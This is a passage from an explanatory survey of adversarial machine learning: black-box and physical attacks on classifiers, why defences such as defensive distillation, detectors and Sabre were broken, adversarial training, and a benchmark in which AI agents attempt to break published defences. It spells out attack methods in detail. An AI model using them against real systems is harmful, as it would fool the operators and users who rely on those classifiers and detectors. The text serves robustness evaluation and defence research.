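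The target was a digit classifier hosted by the company MetaMind, which returned only labels. The researchers drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad and doubled the set six times to get 6,400 images. The substitute classified only 67% of test digits correctly, yet 78.72% of the adversarial examples made on it at ε = 0.3 fooled MetaMind's model. Starting from 150 MNIST test digits instead raised this to 84.24%. A substitute therefore doesn't have to be a good classifier, as long as similar perturbations fool both models.

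Papernot and colleagues also attacked models that Amazon's and Google's hosted services had trained on data the researchers uploaded. The models misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of the adversarial examples, respectively. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) distinguishes the Google model from its own target, Google's Cloud Vision service, which comes already trained on Google's data.

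### Estimating gradients from scores

If the model returns probabilities, the attacker can estimate gradients directly. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, raised and lowered one pixel value at a time and compared the results:

slope ≈ (f(x + h) − f(x − h)) / 2h

Here only the chosen pixel value changes, by h = 0.0001. The function f is a version of Carlini and Wagner's loss that uses logarithms of probabilities instead of logits. If f is 2.00003 after raising the pixel and 1.99997 after lowering it, the slope is 0.00006/0.0002, or 0.3.

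Estimating each slope takes two queries, so one full gradient for Inception v3, which has 268,203 input values, would take 536,406 queries. ZOO avoids this by estimating slopes for 128 values at a time and updating only those. For large images, it also searches for a perturbation of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarges it to fit.

On ImageNet, ZOO found untargeted adversarial examples for 88.9% of images within 1,500 rounds, using up to 384,000 queries per image to estimate up to 192,000 slopes. The average L2 change was 1.20, compared with 0.37 for Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack. A targeted attack to make Inception v3 label a picture of a bagel "grand piano" first succeeded after 15,227 rounds, or about 3.9 million queries.

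Chen and colleagues report that ZOO succeeded in 98.9% of targeted attacks on MNIST, compared with 26.7% for Carlini and Wagner's attack run on a substitute model. But the two methods use queries differently, as the table shows.

| Attack | Model returns | Queries | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute, MetaMind, hand-drawn start | label | 6,400 in total | 78.72% |
| Substitute, Amazon | label | 800 in total | 96.19% |
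| ZOO, Inception v3, any wrong label | probabilities | up to 384,000 per image | 88.9% |
| ZOO, Inception v3, bagel to piano | probabilities | 3.9 million for one image | succeeded |

Once an attacker has trained a substitute model, they can make any number of adversarial examples without further queries, whereas ZOO needs new queries for each image. The targets also differ, and a digit classifier is much easier to imitate than an ImageNet network. Chen and colleagues did not run the substitute attack on ImageNet because they considered it impractical.

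### Attacks that see only the label

Many services return only a label, which usually stays the same when one pixel changes slightly, so ZOO's comparison would give a slope of zero. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Boundary Attack, which needs only the label. It starts with an image that already has a wrong label, such as random noise, and moves it towards the original while keeping the label wrong.

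Each round starts with a random sideways step that keeps the distance to the original the same. If the label is still wrong, the attack takes a small step towards the original. It keeps either step only if the label stays wrong. When about half the sideways steps succeed, the boundary is nearly flat at that scale and the step size is about right. When far fewer succeed, the attack shortens the step. The attack ends when it can hardly move any closer to the original.

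The Boundary Attack needed changes about as small as those of white-box attacks. For the ImageNet network VGG-19, the median squared change per pixel value was 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ with DeepFool, 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ with the Boundary Attack and 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ with Carlini and Wagner's attack. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner's attack made the smallest changes and DeepFool the largest. Brendel and colleagues ran Carlini and Wagner's code with its default settings, so the ImageNet ranking may partly reflect tuning. They also used the Boundary Attack on two commercial models from Clarifai, which recognise brands and celebrities.

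A random walk wastes many queries. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) introduced HopSkipJump, which estimates a gradient from labels alone. According to *Back in Black* (2021), the attack adds noise to an image until the label changes, then finds the boundary by repeatedly halving the distance between that image and the original. Small random changes there produce both labels, and the pattern of labels shows which way the boundary faces. The attack takes a step in the estimated direction and returns to the boundary. *HopSkipJumpAttack* reports that the attack needs significantly fewer queries than earlier label-only attacks.

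*ADBA* (2024) saves queries by comparing directions without locating the boundary exactly. To find which of two directions reaches a wrong label sooner, an attacker could measure each distance to one part in a thousand, which takes about ten halvings per direction, or 20 queries in all. But it can be enough to try both directions at one distance. If only one fools the model, that direction is better, and the comparison takes two queries.

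### Outside the computer

An attacker who can change only an object in front of a camera does not control the exact pixel values. The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) lists lighting, viewing angle and the limits of printing among the obstacles to such attacks.

In the first tests of physical attacks, in 2016, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed adversarial images, photographed them with a phone and gave the photographs to an ImageNet classifier. Many still fooled the classifier, although the finer changes made by many-step attacks survived printing and photographing less well than those made by FGSM. In the same year, Sharif and colleagues printed patterned eyeglass frames that made a face recognition system miss the wearer or identify them as someone else. Eykholt and colleagues later put stickers on a stop sign, and a classifier labelled it as a speed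 limit sign.

Lu and colleagues objected in 2017 that a car's camera views a sign from many distances and angles. Most of their photographs of altered stop signs failed to fool a detector. Distance can weaken an attack because a camera blurs fine patterns that are far away. If a sign is 200 pixels wide in the attacker's image but 20 in the camera's, each camera pixel blends about 100 of the original ones, and neighbouring changes in opposite directions cancel.

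Athalye and colleagues responded by including such variation in the search. Their method, expectation over transformation, looks for an object x′ that maximises the average of

ln P(target | t(x′))

over many random transformations t, such as rotations, changes of distance and changes of lighting. Suppose one pattern gives the target class a probability of 99% from the front and 5% from the side, while another gives 70% from both. The averages are −1.50 and −0.36, so the method prefers the second. With it they made a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle from most viewpoints.

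The turtle disproves the claim that a change of angle always defeats an attack. It does not settle whether attacks on road signs work, because the attacker has to anticipate the conditions, and a classifier given a cropped picture of a sign has an easier task than a detector that must find the sign in a street scene. Lu and colleagues later reported that the stop signs made by Eykholt's group did not fool two standard detectors. Attacks designed for detectors followed in 2018.

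Object detectors can fail in more ways than classifiers. They can mislabel an object, miss it, put it in the wrong place or report one that isn't there, and Guo and colleagues list separate measures for several of these failures. An attack's success rate against a classifier is therefore a poor guide to how often it would make a detector miss an object.

Speech recognition systems were also vulnerable. Carlini and Wagner cite hidden voice commands, sounds that a machine recognises as speech but a person does not, and suggest that a video could use them to make a phone open a malicious web page. They note that these are not strictly adversarial examples, because the sounds do not resemble any original recording. In 2018 they produced true adversarial examples, recordings that sound almost unchanged but that a speech recognition network transcribes as a phrase the attacker chose.

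## Why most defences failed and how testing changed, from 2016

Most defences against these attacks failed soon after publication. They typically stopped the attacks their creators had tried, but adversarial examples still existed, and modified attacks found them. The best-known early case is defensive distillation.

### Defensive distillation

Distillation usually trains a small network to match a large network's probabilities, which carry more information than plain labels. A badly written 7, for example, might get 60% for "7" and 40% for "1". In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) used the same design for both networks and hoped that training the second on the first one's probabilities would make it harder to fool.

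Their method depends on a number called the temperature, T, which divides the logits before the network turns them into probabilities:

probability of class i = exp(zᵢ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(zₙ/T))

Here z₁ to zₙ are the logits. A high temperature brings the probabilities closer together. The method has four steps:

1. Train a network on the correct labels at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Use this network to label every training image with probabilities.
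3. Train a second network on these probabilities at the same temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 when the second network goes into use.

JSMA is an attack that changes as few pixels as possible. At a training temperature of 100, its success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, while accuracy on ordinary images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. The gradients that attackers use shrank by a factor of up to 10³⁰, and Papernot and colleagues concluded that the network had become less sensitive to small changes in its input.

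Papernot et al. had shown that a higher temperature in defensive distillation makes the probabilities less sensitive to the input if the logits stay the same, but the logits change during training. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that when training divides the logits by a temperature of 100, the network learns to make them about 100 times larger. The absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

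Suppose a network with two classes learns a gap of 500 between its logits. At a temperature of 100, the gap shrinks to 5 and the favoured class gets a probability of 99.3%. At a temperature of 1, the other class gets a probability of about 10⁻²¹⁷. The slope is about as small, and the computer rounds it to zero because the 32-bit numbers in Papernot and colleagues' calculations cannot represent anything below about 10⁻⁴⁵. But the network picks the class with the higher logit at any temperature, so every image that fools it at 100 still fools it at 1. Step 4 only hides the slope that an attacker would follow to find such an image.

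Carlini and Wagner changed JSMA to divide the logits by the distillation temperature T, as in training, before calculating gradients. The modified attack made a distilled network classify 96.4% of images as the chosen wrong digit, changing 36.4 pixels on average. On an ordinary network it succeeded 86% of the time and changed an average of 45 pixels. The comparison is not quite fair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks, but it shows that distillation gave little protection.

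In the same month, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the defence also stopped FGSM. This was weak evidence, because FGSM uses the same gradient that had vanished. In August 2016, Carlini and Wagner published a stronger attack that works on logits and succeeded every time on distilled networks. They also broke the defence by transfer, which needs no gradients from the defended network.

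Defensive distillation is a clear case of gradient masking, in which a defence hides the gradients or makes them useless to an attacker, but the model can still be fooled by adversarial examples. Biggio and colleagues had already found the same near-zero gradients in neural networks that detected malicious PDFs.

### Ten detectors

Some researchers tried to detect and reject adversarial examples rather than classify them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers and defeated them all.

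Six of the ten detectors performed much worse than their creators believed, even when the attacker did not know a detector was present. They had looked effective because they were tested on weak attacks. For instance, a detector by Metzen and colleagues caught 99% of examples made with FGSM or JSMA. It caught 81% of those made with Carlini and Wagner's attack, while also rejecting 28% of ordinary images.

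An attacker who knows about a detector can treat it as part of the classifier. Carlini and Wagner combined a digit classifier with Gong and colleagues' detector to make one function with eleven classes, the ten digits and "adversarial". They looked for images that this function assigned to a chosen digit. The detector had caught 98% of adversarial examples when the attack ignored it, but the new attack succeeded every time. The average L2 change rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

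Another detector, by Hendrycks and Gimpel, relied on a statistical difference between real and adversarial MNIST digits. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the edges of the images, where real digits almost always have pixel values of exactly zero and adversarial ones do not. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10.

The most effective detector, by Feinman and colleagues, ran the network many times with different units switched off at random and rejected images whose results varied. Carlini and Wagner first attacked it by merging it with the classifier, but the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples, and the defence would have seemed partly successful if they had stopped there. They then searched for images that produced the target class under many random choices at once, and this attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 it needed changes about five times as large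 as before, though people still could not see them.

### Obfuscated gradients

By 2018, defenders routinely tested against strong many-step attacks, and several new defences appeared to withstand them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on gradient masking that resulted from their design. Athalye and colleagues called this "obfuscated gradients" and broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly. The remaining two of the nine used forms of adversarial training, and their claims held.

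The table lists the three ways in which the defences spoiled gradients.

| Problem | Typical cause | Attacker's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | A step with no useful slope, such as rounding | Replace the step with a smooth approximation when calculating gradients |
| Stochastic gradients | Random changes to the image or the network | Average the gradient over many random choices |
| Vanishing or exploding gradients | A long chain of calculations, such as a loop that repeatedly adjusts the image | Search over different variables, chosen so that the loop has no effect |

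Attackers can get around shattered gradients with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). They run the defended model unchanged to get its output, and use a differentiable approximation of the defence only when computing gradients. Many defences clean up an image without changing it much, so the simplest approximation is to treat the cleaning step as if it returned the same image.

The three-input model from the FGSM example shows how this works. Its weights are (3, −2, 1) and its constant is −0.5, and a positive score means class 1. A defender now rounds every input to one decimal place before the model sees it. The attacker starts from (0.5, 0.4, 0.2), which belongs to class 1, with ε = 0.1:

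1. Rounding leaves this input unchanged, so the score is 0.4 and the answer is correct.
2. Raising the first value to 0.51 has no effect, because it rounds back to 0.5. The same is true of the other two values, so all three slopes are zero and FGSM changes nothing.
3. With BPDA, the attacker ignores the rounding when calculating slopes and gets the gradient of the undefended model, (−1.20, 0.80, −0.40).
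4. FGSM then moves the input to (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). Rounding leaves this unchanged too, the score is −0.2, and the answer is wrong.

The defence has made this input easier to attack, though a test with plain FGSM would count it as robust. An attack on the undefended model needed a budget of about 0.067, but a budget just above 0.05 is now enough, because (0.449, 0.451, 0.149) rounds to (0.4, 0.5, 0.1).

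The next table compares each defence's robust accuracy in its creators' own tests and under the new attacks, where both figures are available. Datasets and budgets differ between defences.

| Defence | Creators' test | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros) | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations, such as rebuilding a picture from clean patches | over 60% | 0% |
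| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (moves the image towards a more probable one) | 46% | 9% |

The paper that proposed random resizing had dismissed an attack over many more random choices as "computationally impossible", but averaging gradients over random choices was enough to defeat the defence. Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training lowered accuracy under attack. Adversarial training alone kept 47% accuracy at the same perturbation budget, while the combined model did worse because it had trained against a weak attack and had not learned to resist a strong one.

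### Signs of a faulty test

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, guidelines that Carlini and colleagues published in 2019, provides a checklist based on these failures. Several items describe results that should not occur if the attack works properly.

| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack succeeds more often than a many-step attack | More steps should find more harmful changes, so the longer search is probably stuck |
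| A black-box or transfer attack beats a white-box attack | The white-box attacker knows more |
| Random noise succeeds where a gradient attack fails | The gradient is not leading anywhere useful |
| A larger budget does not raise the success rate | The attacker can still use every smaller change |
| Doubling the number of steps raises the success rate | The attack stopped too early |
| Attacks designed for the defence do no better than standard ones | The tester may not have found the weak point |

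The rounding defence would show the third sign. If an attacker changes each of the three inputs by a random amount of up to 0.1, about one attempt in 21 fools the model, while plain FGSM never does.

Carlini and colleagues also advise testers to combine attacks image by image. If one attack fools the model on 50 of 100 images and a second attack fools it on the other 50, the robust accuracy is 0%, not 50%.

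The guidelines warn against following their checklist mechanically. A worthless defence could pass every check, and some of the strongest defences known in 2019 had not met all of them. The guidelines place the most emphasis on adaptive attacks, which the tester designs using knowledge of the specific defence. Existing attacks have been shown to work only against existing defences, so their failure against a new one is little evidence that it is robust.

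### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests

Defenders largely accepted this advice. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They examined thirteen recent defences from leading machine learning conferences, almost all of which had already been tested with adaptive attacks, and broke every one. Most were no more robust than an undefended model.

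Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they studied, but they had chosen them to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not an estimate of the failure rate for all defences. They did not choose the defences based on whether the attacks succeeded. They also showed their attacks to the defences' creators, and all who replied accepted that the attacks worked.

The attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than the ones the defenders had tried. Many defenders had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without working out how to adapt it. Others had added complications that made it harder to find adversarial examples. Attacking the whole system directly, including any preprocessing, helped against seven of the thirteen defences.

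Another common fault was a loss function that did not measure whether the attack succeeded. Suppose an attacker has to fool both a classifier and a detector. The attacker gives each model a score that is negative when that model is fooled, and minimises the sum. An image with scores of −1 and −1 fools both and has a sum of −2. An image with scores of 1 and −5 fools only the detector, but its sum is −4, so even a perfect search would choose it over the successful attack.

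Some defences had to be tested with a different kind of attack. For example, k-winners-take-all keeps only the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image alter which values survive, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient is useless to an attacker, as the designers intended. Tramèr and colleagues point out that black-box attacks can work better than gradient-based ones on functions like this.

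They conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single method would have broken all thirteen defences.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein's AutoAttack, which came out a few weeks later, automates the part of testing that does not depend on the defence. Testers had been choosing step sizes and other settings themselves, and a poor choice makes a weak model look robust. Croce and Hein fixed all the settings in advance and used them for every model, dataset and norm.

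AutoAttack combines two versions of PGD with two other attacks, FAB and Square Attack. One version of PGD raises the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss based on a ratio of differences between logits. This ratio does not change when all the logits are multiplied by the same factor, so a distilled network's enlarged logits would not shrink its gradients. FAB looks for the smallest change to the input that alters the model's answer, and Square Attack makes random changes without using gradients. Croce and Hein found that some of these attacks failed badly on certain models, but at least one always worked well.

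By 2022 the RobustBench leaderboard covered more than 120 models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). The leaderboard lists each model's AutoAttack score and the best known estimate of its robust accuracy, which can come from a different attack. A shared test makes it harder for defenders to report only the attacks that their model withstands.

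A fixed set of attacks works best on ordinary networks with usable gradients. Against the rounding defence, three of AutoAttack's four parts would start from a gradient of zero, leaving only Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Randomness in the model can defeat Square Attack too, since Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that gradient-free attacks did poorly on randomised models. Low accuracy under AutoAttack is therefore good evidence that a defence is weak, but high accuracy is little evidence that an unusual defence is strong. Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary.

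### Sabre, a defence from 2024

Not everyone learned these lessons. In 2024, IEEE S&P, a leading computer security conference, accepted a paper on Sabre, a defence that cleans each input before an adversarially trained network classifies it. The paper presented Sabre as robust to adaptive attacks, but its creators later explained that they meant AutoAttack had done no better than PGD.

Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, found figures in the Sabre paper that no correct test could produce. Sabre's accuracy was 92.66% at an L-infinity budget of 0.5, which lets an attacker turn every image grey. On recordings of spoken commands, its accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% under 20 steps of PGD. The language model GPT-4 identified both problems when Carlini gave it the 2019 checklist and screenshots from the paper.

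Sabre's creators changed the code after each of Carlini's first three attacks. He broke all four versions by changing one line each time.

| Version | Problem with the gradient | Carlini's change | Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The test used BPDA although Sabre already had a better gradient | Remove BPDA | 0% |
| 2 | A new rounding step had a slope with the wrong sign | Add BPDA | 0% |
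| 3 | Rounding to eight levels made the gradient zero | Skip the rounding while attacking | 0% |
| 4 | PGD raised accuracy to 100% | Reverse the direction of each step | 4% |

Carlini got the result for version 2 from a model he trained himself with the published code. Version 3 has the same flaw as the three-input example. In version 4, even guessing would have scored about 10%. Carlini did not establish why the gradient pointed the wrong way.

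Carlini says Sabre's creators first told him that the rounding was a necessary part of the original defence, and later told him that the version without it matched their experiments. The conference's reviewers could have spotted the impossible figures without running any code.

### AI agents as attackers

When Tramèr and colleagues claimed that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, they assumed a fixed procedure. An AI agent that reads a defence's code and writes its own attack might do better. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, *AutoAdvExBench*, to test this.

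The search for defences to include in the benchmark started with 612,495 research papers and ended with 211 varied defences that had public code. Most of that code still would not run after a few hours' work. The benchmark contains the 51 implementations that did run, which came from 46 papers. It also contains 24 exercise defences that teachers had rewritten to be easy to analyse, taken from a self-study course.

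An agent receives the defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered versions of the images. It may also read the paper, but this did not help in early experiments. A defence counts as broken if its robust accuracy falls below half its clean accuracy.

The agent works through four steps. The table shows the number of real defences on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, completed each step.

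| Step | Completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defended model on an image | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Attack it with FGSM | 13 |
| Extend this to a many-step attack | 11 |

The agents failed most often at the first stage, before security was at issue. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that version did not contain. The low scores therefore partly reflect trouble with old research code. But the agents also failed at the central problem. When a defence had spoiled the gradients but an attack could still take a step with them, the agents never found the right repair.

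The final version of the benchmark paper, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), added newer models in July 2025. The table combines results from both versions.

| Attacker | Exercise defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The 13% is uncertain because the earlier version gives both 6 and 9 out of 51 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Carlini and colleagues caution that breaking a benchmark entry does not refute the original defence, since they may have set it up imperfectly. Still, agents that broke more than a third of the real defences had automated much of the work that Tramèr and colleagues thought required an expert.

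These scores are a poor guide to what agents can do at the end of 2026. In March 2026, *Claudini* reported that AI agents had devised white-box attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. Agents are well suited to designing attacks because a program can score every attempt, and they can keep revising an attack until the score improves.

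## Defences that held up: stronger adversarial training and certified robustness, from 2017

Adversarial training is the main exception to this record of failure, though its first version was also weak. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014 to train networks on examples generated by FGSM, but the resulting networks resisted only that attack and not attacks that took several smaller steps. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained networks on a many-step attack instead. Their defence was one of the two from ICLR 2018 that survived testing by Athalye and colleagues.

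### Why one-step training failed

Training on FGSM images lowers the loss at the edge of the budget, where FGSM's single step lands. A network can achieve that by becoming robust, but also by bending its loss so that the step passes over the harmful changes. Take an invented network and a single pixel, with ε = 0.1:

| Change to the pixel | 0 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
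| Loss | 0.2 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.2 |

FGSM ends at 0.1, where the loss is as low as at the start, so training has nothing to correct. An attack with steps of 0.025 reaches 0.05 after two steps, where the network gives the correct class a probability of only 14%.

Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM with a large budget learned to classify the narrow set of images it produces but had no robustness against a many-step attack. With a small budget, the loss is often nearly linear, so both attacks find similar images and one-step training is reasonable. In *Fast is better than free* (2020), Wong, Rice and Kolter report that a CIFAR-10 network trained on plain FGSM classified 85.18% of ordinary images correctly and 0.00% under a 50-step attack with a budget of 8/255.

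### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues started from a statement of what a robust network should achieve:

minimise over θ the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where the maximum covers every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here θ is the network's weights, L is the loss, and the average is over images x with labels y. The attacker seeks the inner maximum by changing the image, and the trainer seeks the outer minimum by adjusting the weights. Statisticians had studied problems of this form since Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s. If the inner maximum is low enough for an image, no permitted change can fool the network on it, but an attack may not find the true maximum.

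The trainer also needs to know how to change the weights when the worst δ depends on them. Danskin's theorem shows that, for smooth functions, the trainer can find the worst δ, hold it fixed, and take the gradient with respect to the weights. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because rectified linear units put corners in the loss and the attack finds only an approximate maximum. However, the loss under attack fell steadily during training in the experiments.

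### Projected gradient descent, line by line

For each training image x with label y, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Choose a random perturbation δ, with every entry between −ε and ε.
2. Calculate g, the slopes of the loss with respect to the pixels at x + δ.
3. Add α sign(g) to δ, where α is the step size.
4. Set any entry of δ above ε to ε, and any entry below −ε to −ε.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the attack has taken N steps.
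6. Keep δ fixed and adjust the weights to lower the loss at x + δ.

The first five lines are the PGD attack, and the sixth turns it into adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 brightness levels, a step of 2 levels and seven steps. Suppose one pixel's change starts at +3 and its slope stays positive. The change grows to +5, +7 and then +9, which line 4 cuts back to +8. If the slope had turned negative at +7, the next step would have returned the change to +5. FGSM cannot reverse direction like this because it measures the slope only once.

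Random starts let the attack explore more of the permitted region, which contains many local maxima. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The end points were about as far apart as random points would be, but their losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. Mądry's group conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD, but conceded that rare points with much higher loss could exist. In training, one start per image is enough, because each image gets a new random start every time it is used.

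The table gives their main results. In the transfer attack, the attacker made the images on a separately trained copy of the network.

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, as many steps as in training | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
| Strongest PGD they tried | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 starts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |
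| PGD by transfer | 95.7% | 64.2% |

Although attacks have improved a great deal since 2017, RobustBench lists the network's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 44.04%, less than two points below the original estimate.

Robustness needed larger networks. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, they gave every image the same label, although they could learn to classify ordinary images. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on clean images, which was 95.2% for the CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training. The protection was partly specific to the training attack. Increasing the attack from 7 steps to 20 lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by more than four points, and the MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply at perturbation budgets just above 0.3.

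### TRADES and the price in clean accuracy

Zhang and colleagues (2019) proposed a way to control this cost in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split a network's errors under attack into images it gets wrong anyway and images it gets right until the attacker changes them. Their training method, TRADES, has a separate term for each:

loss on the original image + β × max KL(p(x), p(x + δ))

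The first term rewards correct answers. In the second, p(x) is the list of probabilities for the original image, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the probabilities for the changed image depart from it. The number β sets how much stability counts. Two invented networks with two classes show its effect:

| | Correct class, original image | Correct class, under attack | Total, β = 1 | Total, β = 5 |
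|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 90% | 60% | 0.33 | 1.24 |
| Network B | 60% | 60% | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Network A has the lower loss when β = 1, but network B has the lower loss when β = 5, even though B's predictions are less confident on every ordinary image and no better under attack. Setting β too high can therefore favour stability that has no practical benefit.

The next table applies Zhang and colleagues' split to three CIFAR-10 networks, using their RobustBench scores. The last network is the 2024 record holder.

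| Network | Wrong without an attack | Wrong only under attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 12.86% | 43.10% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | 15.08% | 31.84% | 53.08% |
| Best in 2024 | 6.32% | 19.97% | 73.71% |

TRADES lost about two points of clean accuracy and gained nine points of robust accuracy with the same network design. Part of that gain may have come from the details of training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that robust accuracy on test images starts to fall partway through training, while it keeps rising on the training images. Stopping before this decline improved plain PGD training about as much as most later refinements did. Their network scores 53.42% on RobustBench, slightly above TRADES, but it is twice as wide.

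### One step again, in six minutes

PGD training with N steps takes roughly N times as long as ordinary training. Wong and colleagues returned to FGSM with one change, starting from a random perturbation instead of the original image. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255. They measured accuracy under attack using PGD with 50 steps and ten starts.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
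|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| Seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

The first and fourth rows fail for the same reason. A full step from the original image moves nearly every pixel value to the edge of the budget, as does a step of twice the budget from any point inside it, so the network is never trained on the smaller changes in between. Wong and colleagues call the collapse catastrophic overfitting because accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to zero partway through training, even on the training images. They suggest testing a small batch with PGD during training and stopping when accuracy begins to drop. In the first row, this preserved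 38.86% accuracy under attack but lowered clean accuracy to 71.14%.

With a shorter schedule, one-step training reached 45% in six minutes, while Mądry and colleagues' code took almost 83 hours on the same hardware. Most of the speedup came from a smaller network, the learning-rate schedule and low-precision arithmetic. When Wong and colleagues applied the same changes to seven-step training, it reached 45% in 17 minutes, so the single step accounts for less than a threefold speedup.

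Wong and colleagues also describe their method as being as effective as PGD training, but in their own table seven-step training is more than four points ahead when it gets the full schedule. Their result is still striking, because the method takes little compute and its RobustBench score of 43.21% is close to that of the 2017 network.

### More images, real and generated

If adversarially trained networks overfit, more training images should help, and adding them has been the largest source of progress on CIFAR-10. The effect is easy to see on RobustBench, where several groups used the same architecture, WideResNet-70-16, with different training sets.

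| Training images | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 2020 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| CIFAR-10 and extra photographs | 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| CIFAR-10 and 100 million generated images | 2021 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| CIFAR-10 and 50 million generated images | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison because they come from one paper. Extra photographs added almost nine points of robust accuracy and nearly six of clean accuracy, so raising one does not always lower the other. The 2023 network used half as many generated images as the 2021 one but did better, because the images came from a better generator. Training methods also changed between the papers.

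Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how far this could go. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images of varying quality, and fitted the loss to a formula:

loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

N is the number of weights and D is the number of images. The first two terms shrink as the network and training set grow, while E stays constant. Better images lower both B and E.

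The fitted formula implied that the previous record-holding network was too large for the number of images it was trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, using the same amount of computation and more images. It scored 71.59%, almost a percentage point above the previous record. Their largest network used 300 million generated images and reached 73.71%.

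The formula also predicts a ceiling of about 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Reaching the human level with present methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. This estimate extrapolates across nearly nine orders of magnitude. It is good evidence that scaling these methods is a hopeless way to reach human performance, but it reveals little about what a better method would need.

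### How people did on the same images

A ceiling below 100% could mean that some altered images no longer match their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues asked three members of their research team to classify the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Their average accuracy was about 64%, which was 25% lower than on the unaltered versions. GPT-4 got 44% right.

The researchers judged 727 of the images to be invalid. In some, the object had become unrecognisable. In 39% of the 727, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, for instance because a horse now looked like another animal. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

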